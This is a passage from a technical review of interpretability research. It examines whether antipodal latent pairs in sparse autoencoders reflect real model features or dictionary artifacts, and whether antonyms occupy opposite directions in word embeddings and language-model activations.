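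The antipodal pairs in DINOv2 are also hard to explain by competition alone. Packing depends on which features activate together, but in DINOv2 co-activation was only weakly related to the similarity of directions. The SAE dictionary containing these pairs also has more than 40 directions per dimension, well beyond the range in which antipodal pairs are the best arrangement, and only a few of its directions form such pairs. However, an SAE can create antipodal pairs that the model itself does not have.

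## The case that they are by-products of sparse dictionaries

According to the by-product account, an SAE whose latents cannot go negative will produce opposed pairs from almost any activations, so an opposed pair is weak evidence about the network. This constraint produces nearly antipodal pairs. Training for sparsity mostly produces latents that fire on different tokens, and their directions have only slightly negative cosine similarities.

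### One quantity, two latents

Suppose the activations vary along a single line, so that each token has one number x. The SAE rebuilds x from an offset b and its latents. One latent covers the values above b and another the values below it:

f₊ = ReLU(x − b), f₋ = ReLU(b − x)

x̂ = b + f₊ − f₋

This is exact for any b, so the sparsity penalty determines b. The two activations add up to |x − b|, whose average is smallest when b is the median of x. If x takes the values 1 to 9 on nine tokens, the median is 5 and the activations total 20. With b set to 1, an SAE would need only one latent, but the activations would total 36.

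One latent is enough when the median is also the lowest value. If six tokens are at 0 and four more are at 1, 2, 3 and 4, the median is 0, the lowest value. If four tokens are at 0 and six more are at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the median is between 1 and 2. Moving b from 0 to 1 then lowers the total from 21 to 19, and a second latent fires on the four tokens at 0. If x measures how much a text is about sport, this second latent fires on texts that have nothing to do with sport. A reader might well find a topic in those texts, although the latent represents only the absence of sport.

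Dorrell (2026) proved in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that this pattern is general. For one-dimensional data and a small penalty, the optimal dictionary needs one latent if the variable is at its minimum on more than half of the inputs, and two latents with opposite directions otherwise. Adding more latents doesn't improve the dictionary, even if the data include a separate cluster of extreme values. In a simulation with ten latents available, only two were ever active. Since b is the median, neither latent of a pair fires on more than half of the inputs, which fits the observation that dense latents in language models fire on less than 50 percent of inputs.

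The two latents never fire together, but their activation correlation is well above −1 because each varies in strength while the other stays at zero. If x is normally distributed around zero, the correlation is −1/(π − 1), or about −0.47.

Rare quantities also split if they vary in both directions. For example, if a temperature value is neutral on 98 percent of tokens, positive on 1 percent and negative on 1 percent, the median is neutral and has data on both sides. Dorrell extends the result to many dimensions, where the number of latents depends on how many rays from the offset are needed to reach all the data. For points arranged in a cross, a dictionary with 30 latents used only four, one for each arm.

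This derivation holds regardless of why the data lie on both sides of the offset. A network that stores temperature on a line and one that packs recipes and baseball onto a line would both give the SAE two-sided data, so the SAE would return an antipodal pair for either network. This is the by-product account's best argument, because it means the pair alone cannot support any of the other three accounts over the rest.

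The theorem concerns an ideal dictionary with the classic sparsity penalty, which trained SAEs may not match. Dorrell therefore tested a similar condition, which limits how the directions and firing patterns of any two latents in an optimal dictionary can be related. At least one trained SAE behaves much as the theory requires. On the kind of text used to train it, an SAE for GPT-2 small met the condition in all of about 14 million pairs, but it did not do so on code or on French and German text.

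If the pairs arise because latents can't take negative values, allowing negative values should remove them. Dorrell reports that the dense pairs disappear with AbsTopK, the signed design described earlier. Wieciech and colleagues found that their signed SAE matched an ordinary SAE with twice as many latents on synthetic data built from two-sided axes.

The results on real activations are less clear. Wieciech and colleagues found that half-width signed SAEs matched or beat full-width ordinary ones at three of six sites and came within 0.025 of their R² at the other three. But at matched sparsity, the share of latents that never fired was 35 to 82 percentage points higher in the ordinary SAEs, so much of the reduction in width probably came from dropping unused latents rather than merging pairs. Nelson and colleagues found that switching from TopK to AbsTopK cut reconstruction error by 30 to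 40 percent on synthetic data but raised it in both of the real models they tested. The increase contradicts the results of Zhu and colleagues, perhaps because of differences in training. If split axes took up a large part of real dictionaries, merging them should have helped more reliably.

### Dense latents

Dense latents, which fire on a large share of tokens, provide the best evidence of splitting in real models. Sun and colleagues studied them mainly in a public set of SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 2B. They used the antipodality score described earlier, which is the highest product of a latent's encoder and decoder cosines with any other latent. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, particularly those active on more than 30 percent of tokens. If the two cosines are equal, a score of 0.9 means each is about −0.95. The score rose with firing frequency in both GPT-2 and Gemma, and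 in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

TopK SAEs have no penalty on the size of activations, so Dorrell's theorem does not strictly cover them. Splitting the line between two latents still helps, because a token near the middle needs neither, which leaves room for another among the k active latents. A single latent measured from the bottom of the line would have to be active on nearly every token.

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents are an artifact of training, as many researchers had suspected. They found the subspace spanned by the dense latents of an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, and set the model's activations in that subspace to zero. A new SAE trained on the altered activations learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared as before. The results were the same for dictionaries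 of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

This result partly supports both sides. The model's activations vary along these directions on a large share of tokens, so the dense latents are not noise from training. But the split into two latents comes from the SAE, so counting them as two features of the model would count one quantity twice.

The retraining experiment is stronger evidence for the subspace than for any single line in it. Dense latents are often active together, so an SAE could rebuild the same activations from different sets of lines within the subspace. Sun and colleagues warn that the lines their SAEs found may not be the ones the model uses. In that case, the two latents in a pair would be opposite ends of a mixture of the model's own lines.

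Explanations were found for fewer than half of the dense latents. Some of these track position, such as the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Others, which made up 40 percent of the dense latents at layer 25, lie mostly in directions that hardly affect the choice of the next token. One pair of these closely follows the entropy of the model's output, which measures how uncertain the model is about that token. Other dense latents separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from the remaining words, or raise or lower the probability of tokens that begin with a particular letter.

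Position and entropy are scales, so their ends are opposed as high and low are. But they describe where a token is and how confident the model is, rather than opposite meanings like "hot" and "cold". One pair in the middle layers seems to have no fixed meaning. In one text, one latent fired on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, they fired on healthcare and on a press conference.

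Dense latents are also a small part of a dictionary. Sun and colleagues report that 21 of the letter latents at layer 25 were dense, making up 20 percent of all dense latents there. This implies about 105 dense latents out of 16,384. Their results explain many of the most conspicuous antipodal pairs, but don't establish what the rarer pairs represent.

### What a fixed budget does to correlations

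In a TopK SAE, exactly k of the m latents normally fire on each token. Let aᵢ be 1 if latent i fires and 0 if it does not. The sum of all the aᵢ is always k, so its variance is zero:

0 = Var(a₁ + … + a_m) = Σ Var(aᵢ) + Σ Cov(aᵢ, aⱼ)

where the last sum runs over all ordered pairs of different latents. The variances are positive, so the covariances must add up to a negative number. If all the variances are equal, the average correlation between two latents is

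−1/(m − 1)

For 16,384 latents, that is about −0.00006, which is far too small to explain any particular pair. But the constraint also requires each latent's covariances with all the others to add up to minus its own variance. If a latent for French text often fires together with latents for French grammar, its covariances with other latents must be negative enough to compensate. Every TopK dictionary will therefore contain negative correlations, whatever the model represents.

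This argument is about whether latents fire, not how strongly. It also requires the same number of latents to fire on every token. BatchTopK, a common variant of TopK, fixes only the total for a batch of tokens, and SAEs based on ReLU or JumpReLU don't fix the number at all.

### Exclusive latents from features that occur together

Sparsity can reverse the sign of a correlation. Suppose a network has a feature for "dog", active on 10 percent of tokens, and one for "labrador", active on 2 percent and only when "dog" is. Their correlation is +0.43. An SAE with a latent for each needs two active latents on every labrador token. It can use just one by adding the "dog" direction to the labrador latent and keeping the dog latent off on those tokens. The dog latent then fires on 8 percent of tokens, never together with the labrador latent, and the correlation becomes −0.04.

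This effect is called absorption. *A is for Absorption* (2024) demonstrated it in toy models, including one with a batch TopK SAE, which has no sparsity penalty. Dorrell's general explanation is that an optimal dictionary cannot contain a feature that is active only when another one is, unless the two have the same direction. Absorption makes the two features mutually exclusive, which dictionary learning readily allows.

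Absorption can explain why two latents never fire together, but not why their directions are opposite. If the "dog" and "labrador" directions are perpendicular and equally long, the labrador latent, which contains both, has a cosine of +0.71 with the dog latent.

Sparsity can also produce antipodal pairs from combinations of features. Suppose a network stores colour on one axis, with red at +1 and green at −1, and shape on a perpendicular axis, with circle at +1 and square at −1. Every picture has one colour and one shape. An SAE with a latent for each colour and each shape needs two active latents per picture, with a total activation of 2. An SAE with a latent for each of the four combinations needs only one, with an activation of √2 (about 1.41). The sparsity penalty is therefore lower with the combinations, and SAEs mostly learned them in toy experiments of this kind.

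The latents for "red circle" and "green square" are then exactly antipodal, while those for "red circle" and "red square" are perpendicular. Someone who saw only the dictionary might conclude that the network has an axis running from red circles to green squares. The SAE's result is understandable, because the activations in this example lie only on the diagonals and never along the colour and shape axes that the designer intended. A dataset that also included colours without shapes and shapes without colours would give an SAE more evidence of those axes.

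### Dictionaries that are too small or too sparse

An SAE with too few latents can learn directions with negative components that the network's features do not have. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on data with two perpendicular features. The second feature was active on 10 percent of the inputs that contained the first and on 20 percent of the others. The latent learned the first feature minus a small amount of the second.

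The latent's component along the second feature is negative because that feature's average is lower when the first feature is present. The SAE's offset can add 0.2 of the second feature to every reconstruction, which is the correct average when the first is absent. When the first is present, the correct average is 0.1, so the latent reduces the error by subtracting 0.1. A stronger sparsity penalty did not prevent this, because a negative component does not make the latent fire more often. An SAE with two latents learned both features correctly.

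Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to trained SAEs and measuring how far the existing latents shifted along the new directions. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2b, this shift shrank as the dictionary grew from 128 to 65,536 latents, but it never reached zero. Absorption gets worse in wider dictionaries, so changing the width alone is unlikely to remove both problems.

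A dictionary with enough latents has a similar problem if too few of them can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) used a toy model with five perpendicular features, with two active on average. One feature was negatively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an average of two active latents learned the true features. They then started another SAE from the true features but allowed only 1.8 active latents on average. Training moved this SAE away from the true features, and the latents for the other four each gained a negative component of the negatively correlated feature.

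The reconstruction loss rewards this mistake. In a larger toy model with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limited the SAE to 5 active latents. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features under the same limit. They expect a latent for French poetry to pick up a negative component of "Harry Potter" in the same way, only because the two seldom appear together. They also note that the negative of a feature's direction need not correspond to any valid concept.

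Many public SAEs may have this fault. In Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, SAEs detected known concepts best with roughly 200 active latents, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that public SAEs commonly have fewer than 100. The right number could differ for other models and layers.

Hedging produces only small negative cosines. Subtracting 0.1 of a perpendicular feature gives a cosine of about −0.1 with that feature, so hedging cannot explain a pair with a cosine near −1. But it does make a latent's direction depend on which features it fires with, because latents acquire negative components of features they seldom occur with. This could partly explain the weak correlation of 0.28 between co-firing and similarity of direction in DINOv2, because the SAE in that study allowed only eight active latents per patch.

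### Rare opposites look uncorrelated

The value of −p/(1 − p) derived earlier, for two equally common on/off features that never fire together, is a special case of a general limit. If two latents fire on shares p and q of tokens, their correlation satisfies

r ≥ −√[ p/(1 − p) · q/(1 − q) ]

This holds for any non-negative activations. Their covariance cannot fall below minus the product of their means, and a latent that rarely fires has a standard deviation that is large compared with its mean.

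| First latent fires on | Second latent fires on | Lowest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of tokens | 50% of tokens | −1 |
| 30% | 30% | −0.43 |
| 10% | 10% | −0.11 |
| 50% | 1% | −0.10 |
| 1% | 1% | −0.01 |

A correlation below −0.11 is therefore possible only if at least one of the two latents is dense, so the most negatively correlated pairs in a dictionary will mainly involve dense latents. Sign splitting is most common among dense latents, and their lines often track position or entropy.

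Latents for hot and cold things would be much further down the list. If each fires on 0.1 percent of tokens, their correlation cannot be lower than −0.001. In weather reports alone, where each might fire on 30 percent of tokens, the limit would be −0.43. A strong negative correlation over general text is therefore poor evidence that two latents encode opposites, and the lack of one is no evidence against opposition.

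### One latent, two recovered features

Sign splitting turns one quantity into two latents. The reverse error, in which one latent is counted as two features, appears in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*. The paper audits SAEs trained on a toy network that had to store 32 known features in eight dimensions and represented 22 of them. The audit counted a feature as recovered if its direction had a cosine of at least 0.90 with some latent's direction, ignoring the sign, as is common in such tests.

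By this measure, an SAE with 128 latents, four active at a time, recovered all 22 features. But features 1 and 8 had almost exactly opposite directions in the network (cosine −0.9998), and the same latent best matched both. It fired on every test input that contained feature 1 and on none that contained feature 8. A second latent matched another antipodal pair in the same way, so the audit counted two latents as recovering four features.

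According to the audit, the SAE learned one latent per shared line. But a test that ignores the sign would also have chosen the same latent for both features if the dictionary had a second latent that pointed the opposite way and was slightly less well aligned. In either case, the match doesn't show whether the latent detects the feature, and keeping the sign of the cosine would have exposed the problem.

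In a deliberately degraded SAE with up to 13 active latents, three of the 18 matches never fired, and all three involved antipodal pairs. An earlier run had 17 such failures among 22 matches, mostly because other latents filled the 13 active places. The counts evidently depend on the training run, and the audit used one toy network and one run per SAE. It also tested a public SAE for GPT-2 small on 83 concepts, with a looser threshold of 0.5. Seven concepts had a matching latent, and one of those latents never fired. Nobody knows the true features of GPT-2 small, so antipodal geometry may not be the cause there.

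Features 1 and 8 were independent synthetic inputs with no meaning, and the network put them on one line because it had too few dimensions. The competition account is therefore correct for this network. However, its activations along that line would look much like those of a network that stores a single two-sided quantity there. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to know what the inputs on each side have in common, and the directions in the dictionary do not show this.

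## Are opposite words represented in opposite directions?

The easiest way to check whether opposite words have opposite directions is to measure the cosine between the vectors for known antonyms. It is positive in most cases, and often high. If opposite meanings had opposite directions, a pair like "hot" and "cold" would have a cosine close to −1.

### Why shared contexts bring antonyms together

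Methods such as word2vec learn a word's vector from the words around it, and opposites appear in similar contexts. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold". A language model likewise has to give both words a high probability after "the water is".

Skip-gram, a common version of word2vec, has a vector w for each word and a vector c for each context word. Training raises w · c for words that occur near each other and lowers it for random combinations. Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu (2016), in *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction*, give the full objective. With the dot product as the measure of similarity, its ideal solution is

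w · c = log [ P(c | w) / (k P(c)) ]

where P(c | w) is the share of w's neighbours that are c, P(c) is the probability of drawing c at random, and k is the number of random draws for each real neighbour. Subtracting the equation for "cold" from the one for "hot" gives

(hot − cold) · c = log [ P(c | hot) / P(c | cold) ]

If "water" is equally common near both words, the right-hand side is log 1, or 0. If "steam" is four times as common near "hot", it is log 4, or about 1.4. So the difference between the two vectors reflects only the contexts that tell the words apart. (Real vectors have too few dimensions to satisfy these equations exactly.)

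Opposites also tend to occur close together. Cao, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025) found in *On the Distinctive Co-occurrence Characteristics of Antonymy* that this tendency is distinctive of opposites. In "hot and cold water", a window of five words on each side covers nearly the same neighbours for "hot" and "cold", which should make their vectors even more similar.

If the shared part of "hot" and "cold" is three times as long as the differing part, the earlier formula gives them a cosine of 0.8. In coordinates, hot = (3, 1) and cold = (3, −1), where the first number stands for "about temperature" and the second for polarity, the side of the scale on which a word falls. If "scorching" is (3, 2), its cosine is 0.96 with "hot" and 0.61 with "cold". Words unrelated to temperature would have a cosine near 0 with all three. "Cold" is therefore closer to "hot" than nearly all of the vocabulary is,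 even though the two are exactly opposite in polarity, because polarity accounts for only a tenth of the squared length of each of these two vectors.

Real word vectors show the same pattern. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha et al., 2016) lists the nearest neighbours of several words in GloVe, another set of vectors derived from co-occurrence. The nearest neighbour of "east" is "west", followed by "north" and "south". The closest neighbours of "expensive" include "pricey" and "costly", but also "cheaper" and "inexpensive".

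### Early measurements

In *Computing Lexical Contrast*, Mohammad, Dorr and colleagues (2013) compared 1,358 pairs of opposites from WordNet with the same number of synonym pairs and random pairs. Each set of three pairs shared a word, so "agitation" and "calmness" were matched with "agitation" and "ferment". They scored each pair by how similar the two words' contexts were in the British National Corpus. Opposites averaged 0.064, synonyms 0.056 and random pairs 0.036.

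Opposites thus had slightly more similar contexts than synonyms did. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the standard deviation of 0.071 among the opposites, so the score is little help in telling whether an individual pair are opposites or synonyms. The synonyms were also rather loose, such as "agitation" and "ferment", which may have lowered their average.

Scheible, Schulte im Walde and Springorum (2013) argued in *Uncovering Distributional Differences between Synonyms and Antonyms in a Word Space Model* that antonyms do differ in the contexts they appear in, but only for certain kinds of context word. "Happy" and "unhappy" can both describe a man, so the nouns that follow them are alike. But a happy man smiles and laughs while an unhappy one cries and moans, so the verbs nearby should differ.

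They tested this on 97 synonym pairs and 97 antonym pairs of German adjectives that people had rated as strong examples. When they built the vectors from nearby verbs only, a single cut-off on the cosine, with synonyms above it and antonyms below, classified 66.5 percent of the pairs correctly, against 50 percent for guessing. Their best result was 70.6 percent, from a method that compared each word's synonyms with its own antonyms and used only contexts with nouns that both adjectives modify. Nouns gave 53.6 percent in the same setting. Contexts therefore carry some information about polarity, but a vector that mixes all of them largely hides it.

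### Pushing antonyms apart

Several groups responded by changing the vectors. The counter-fitting method of Mrkšić and colleagues starts from finished vectors and a list of known antonyms, and adds a penalty for each antonym pair. With their settings the penalty is

max(0, cos(u, v))

which is zero as soon as the two vectors are perpendicular. Other terms pull synonyms together and keep the rest of the space roughly as it was. Even this method, which exists to separate antonyms, does not aim for opposite directions.

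Counter-fitting with 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs raised the correlation between GloVe's similarities and human ratings from 0.41 to 0.58. Using only WordNet's antonyms raised it to 0.52. Nguyen and colleagues instead used lists of antonyms and synonyms while training skip-gram vectors. In the original vectors, a random antonym pair had a lower cosine than a random synonym pair about 65 percent of the time. In the new vectors, that figure was 90 percent for adjectives, 81 percent for verbs and 72 percent for nouns.

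Both methods take their antonyms from dictionaries. Their success confirms that cosine similarity separated antonyms from synonyms poorly in the original vectors, but it doesn't show whether those vectors contained the distinction in some other form.

In *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings*, Samenko, Tikhonov and Yamshchikov (2020) trained a small network to transform existing word vectors so that synonyms moved together and antonyms moved apart. They then tested it on 14,788 pairs of words absent from its training data. The network's only input for these words was their original vectors, so any information it used must have been in those vectors. A classifier told synonyms from antonyms with 65 to 73 percent accuracy on the original vectors and 75 to 88 percent on the transformed ones.

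So the original vectors contain information that helps identify antonyms, but extracting it takes a non-linear transformation. Some of that information may concern spelling rather than meaning. The best results came from FastText, which can build a word's vector from strings of letters, so prefixes such as "un-" may have helped.

### The component that all embeddings share

In transformers, a second effect hides opposition. Their input embeddings tend to share a large component, which raises the cosine between any two words. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* gives the average cosine for 13 models, all positive, ranging from 0.02 to 0.53.

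A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose each vector is m + x, where m is the same for every word and x is the word's own part, perpendicular to m and equally long for all words. If the own parts of different words are unrelated, the average cosine is

c = ‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + ‖x‖²)

If two words' own parts are exact opposites, x and −x, the formula used for "hot" and "cold" gives a cosine of 2c − 1.

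| Model | Average cosine (measured) | Cosine of exact opposites (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 0.02 | −0.95 |
| GPT-2 | 0.27 | −0.46 |
| BERT-base, uncased | 0.44 | −0.12 |
| DistilBERT | 0.53 | +0.06 |

In DistilBERT, the shared component would give even perfect opposites a slightly positive cosine. But it only partly explains why cosines near −1 are absent, because they are also absent in RoBERTa-base, where the shared component is tiny. The rest must come from what antonyms have in common as words about the same subject.

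*Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?* (2026) builds scales from the differences between antonyms' vectors because subtracting one word's vector from another's removes the component they share.

*Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (Korun, 2026) sorted the input embeddings of 11 transformers into 40 clusters per model and measured the cosine similarity of 231 antonym pairs. Antonyms in the same cluster had cosines of about 0.65 to 0.75, and antonyms in different clusters had cosines of about 0.40 to 0.50. Some of that gap is automatic because clustering groups similar vectors, but both ranges are far from −1, the cosine of vectors that point in opposite directions.

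Korun also fitted a polarity axis to the antonym pairs in each cluster and found that it spanned 0.87 to 1.11 times the cluster's radius on average. This is weak evidence that polarity organises the clusters. Each model had only 3 to 11 clusters with at least two antonym pairs, and an axis fitted to two unrelated pairs would also give a ratio of about 1, because the axis follows the words it is fitted to.

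Larger models make raw cosines even harder to interpret. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) compared the vectors that a range of models produced for about 80,000 single words. Random pairs of words had higher cosines in LLaMA, OpenELM and OpenAI's ADA than in older models such as word2vec. They also replaced a word in a sentence with its antonym, and in every model they tested, the vector of a later word moved less than they expected from a reversal of meaning.

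### A relation that probes find and cosines miss

In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) looked for antonymy inside three language models (Pythia-70M, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B). They took 1,000 word pairs from WordNet for each of four relations (synonym, antonym, more general term, and more specific term) and added 1,000 random pairs.

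They first measured cosines at the embedding layer, a middle layer and the final layer. In Pythia, the cosines for synonyms and antonyms differed modestly at the embedding layer and not at all later. In GPT-2 and Llama, the cosines also became nearly the same for every kind of pair, except for a slight difference at Llama's final layer.

They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use a weighted sum of the entries of an activation vector, to identify which of the five groups a pair belonged to. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. Each pair appeared in short sentences such as "The word happy relates to sad", and no word occurred in both the training and the test pairs. The table gives the accuracy at each model's best layer.

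| Kind of pair | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| More specific term | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| More general term | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Synonyms | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

Antonymy was the easiest relation to detect in all three models, and synonymy was the hardest. The information was spread over many layers. The probe's accuracy in identifying antonyms averaged 0.91 across all of Llama's layers.

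A probe can distinguish antonyms from synonyms even when both pairs have the same cosine similarity, because cosine similarity combines all the coordinates into one number. For example, suppose three coordinates represent topic, polarity and formality, and a word is at (10, 1, 1). Its antonym is at (10, −1, 1), and a less formal synonym is at (10, 1, −1). Both pairs have a cosine similarity of 100/102, or about 0.98. But the antonyms differ only in polarity and the synonyms only in formality, so a classifier that weighs the coordinates separately can tell the pairs apart.

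The sign of the difference also depends on the order of subtraction. Subtracting the antonym from the word gives +2 for polarity, and the reverse gives −2. Synonyms give 0, which lies between the two, so no single cut-off separates antonyms in both orders from synonyms. A non-linear step such as taking the absolute value solves this. A language model that reads both words in one sentence has many non-linear steps, so it could compute that the words differ in polarity and represent the result along a separate direction, which a linear probe could then detect. Diera and Scherp did not test this explanation, but it fits their results.

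A direction that represents the antonym relation applies to "hot" and "cold" as well as to "long" and "short", so finding one does not show that "hot" and "cold" themselves have opposite directions in any part of the space.

The cosines and the probe results are also less comparable than they seem, because Diera and Scherp measured the cosines on words without their sentences, whereas the probes had the sentences. In addition, a probe may detect antonyms by their form. According to Mohammad and colleagues, more distinct pairs of opposites are made with prefixes and suffixes, like "clear" and "unclear", than are pairs like "hot" and "cold", though this count does not consider how often people use each pair. A probe could learn to recognize "un-" even when the training and test words are separate. It would help to repeat the test on antonyms that share no stem, with random pairs made by shuffling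 those antonyms.

### Changing the sparse features

Diera and Scherp also used public SAEs with 32,768 latents. For each relation, they selected the latents that a linear probe weighted most heavily, 256 in Llama and 296 in the smaller models. They then either added these latents to random pairs, to see whether the probe would detect the relation, or set them to zero in real examples.

In Llama, adding the antonymy latents raised the share of random pairs that the probe labelled as antonyms by 79 percentage points. Removing them caused 62 percent of antonym pairs to lose their correct label. The corresponding figures for synonymy were 66 percentage points and 24 percent. In GPT-2, adding latents had close to zero effect and removing them had a small effect. The effects in Pythia were modest and unstable. Changing the same number of random latents had less than a tenth of the effect.

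Diera and Scherp stress that these interventions acted on the probe, not on the model's output. Altering a linear probe's most heavily weighted inputs has to change its prediction, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether Llama uses these latents. It does show that, at least in Llama, less than 1 percent of the dictionary carries much of the information the probe uses. But 256 latents are far more than the two expected if a single pair of opposed latents encoded antonymy.

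### Do antonym differences share a direction?

If antonymy were a single direction, the difference vector between "hot" and "cold" would be roughly parallel to the one between "long" and "short". *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) scored how closely difference vectors share a direction within each of six relations. Antonymy scored 0.12 in older word vectors, 0.05 in LLaMA, 0.01 in ModernBERT and 0.00 in LLaDA. All six relations scored low, with a maximum of 0.18 in any model.

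We should expect a score near zero even if every pair of antonyms has a clean axis. Temperature and length are different quantities, so their axes need not be parallel. The order of the words in each pair is also arbitrary. If a list of N differences contains every pair in both orders, the differences cancel, and their average cosine is −1/(N − 1) no matter how well the model represents each scale.

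A positive score would be ambiguous too. In *Analogies minus analogy test*, Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) point out that the vector differences between paired words can be roughly parallel just because the first words lie in one region and the second words in another. With antonyms, this would happen if every pair put the favourable word first. "Kind" minus "cruel" would be similar to "happy" minus "sad", but "kind" minus "sad" might be just as similar to either. Fournier et al. therefore compare the real pairs with shuffled ones and count only the extra similarity of the real pairs as evidence of a relation.

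Fournier and colleagues also explain why the analogy test is misleading here. A model passes that test if king − man + woman is closest to "queen". Expanding the score shows that its largest term is usually the similarity between "king" and "queen", not how well the difference between them matches the difference between "man" and "woman". Antonyms are already similar, so a model could pass such a test on antonym pairs that share no direction.

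Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, studied the differences directly, using thousands of words with vectors from word2vec, GloVe, BERT and two OpenAI embedding models. The raw cosines of antonyms and synonyms were similar. Luisto then trained classifiers to tell antonyms from synonyms, with no word in both the training and the test pairs. A linear classifier was 47 to 52 percent accurate, no better than the 50 percent expected from guessing, while a small neural network reached 64 to 85 percent. This is the pattern to expect from the argument about +2 and −2, unless the pairs are in a consistent order.

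Luisto's main finding was a pattern in a plot made with UMAP, a method that flattens high-dimensional data while keeping neighbours together where possible. The differences formed a swirl, with antonyms and synonyms in largely separate strands. Classifying the pairs by their position in the plot was up to 97 percent accurate, but the plot was made using the test pairs too, so Luisto warns against comparing this figure with the accuracy of ordinary classifiers. The swirl disappeared when UMAP compared the differences by cosine instead of distance, so it may depend on how far apart the two words are as well as on direction. Luisto has no explanation for the swirl.

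MoE-ASD, a 2021 classifier that Luisto cites, is based on the assumption that antonyms differ on only a few dimensions, which vary from pair to pair. The results above favour this view over a single direction for opposition. It is also compatible with Kozlowski and colleagues' semantic scales, since they averaged antonym pairs only within each scale.

### Opposite words and opposite features

Strong evidence from context counts, word2vec, GloVe and the embeddings of many transformers indicates that whole-word vectors for antonyms point in similar directions. The way these vectors are learned explains the similarity. This result rules out the simplest version of the antonymy account, in which opposite words have vectors pointing in opposite directions. It doesn't rule out the version about features, because two words can share most of their features and still be opposite on one.

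Studies have found polarity only in the difference between the two words' vectors or in a comparison the model makes when it reads both words. The evidence that models contain this information is fairly good, especially for Llama 3.1, although prefixes may explain part of that evidence. The evidence that models represent polarity as opposite directions is weaker, because any two word vectors point in opposite directions when measured from their midpoint.

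## Do opposed features have opposite meanings?

Most measurements on word vectors started from known antonyms. Researchers can also start from the features an SAE has learned, pick out the opposed ones and work out what each responds to. Anyone who has to label an antipodal pair also starts from the features.

### Opposite labels in Gemma Scope

An online study of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, examined the relationship between opposed features and opposite meanings in both directions. It used SAEs for layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B. A language model had written a short label for each latent.

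For each layer, the study picked 20 pairs of concepts with opposite labels, such as "happy" and "sad". When several latents were labeled with the same concept, it compared every combination. It computed the cosine between the paired latents in both the encoder and the decoder, and did the same for 20 random pairs of latents. On average, the opposite pairs had cosines close to those of the random pairs.

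Twenty pairs are enough to rule out a strong general tendency for opposites to be antipodal. If a quarter of the pairs had been antipodal (a cosine of −1) and the rest unrelated, the average cosine would have been about −0.25. But the sample is too small to show that no opposites are antipodal.

The result also depends on what the latents represent. A latent labelled "sadness" may respond to any mention of sadness. If the features for mentions of two opposites were antipodal, they would cancel in a sentence that contains both, which is a reason not to expect them to be antipodal. The SAE could also represent an axis from happy to sad with latents that have other labels. So the study is stronger evidence against expecting latents with opposite labels to have opposite directions than against such axes existing.

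### The most opposed pairs

The study then searched all of the roughly 134 million pairs in the dictionary of 16,384 latents for those with the most opposed decoder directions. It listed the top ten for each layer, and none of the 20 looks like a pair of opposites. The table gives some of them, with the labels shortened.

| Layer | Cosine | One latent | The other latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.99 | "Great" in phrases or titles | Questions about measurements and conversions |
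| 10 | −0.96 | Sports injuries | Celestial bodies and their influence on life |
| 10 | −0.95 | Countries, particularly Canada and China | Critical evaluation or analysis |
| 10 | −0.92 | Cooking and recipes | Baseball games and players |
| 20 | −0.99 | The beginning of a text | Technical jargon and programming terms |
| 20 | −0.98 | Proper nouns | Structured data or identifiers |
| 20 | −0.96 | Scientific research and modelling | Lubrication and mechanical properties |

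If the labels are right, recipes and baseball really are nearly antipodal in this dictionary.

However, the labels themselves are open to doubt, with good reason. The study also listed the pairs with the most similar directions, and most of their labels are just as unrelated. At layer 10, a latent labelled as weather has a cosine of 0.92 with one labelled as scientific terminology, and a latent labelled as modal verbs has a cosine of 0.90 with one labelled as Java interfaces. One latent, labelled as phrases about points in time, appears in three of the ten most similar pairs, with partners labelled as medical terms, scientific terminology and women's mental health.

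Latents with such similar directions should at least be related. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), an audit of latent pairs with high positive cosines, gives an example from another SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Two latents have a cosine of 0.79, but both fire on only about 9 percent of the tokens on which at least one fires. They are interpreted there as two subclasses of one category. That interpretation requires two separate passes over the latents' contexts to each find distinct subclasses with a common parent. Labels like "modal verbs" and "Java interfaces" have no obvious common parent. If the labels are this unreliable for similar directions, a mismatch between the labels of opposed directions is weak evidence that their meanings are unrelated.

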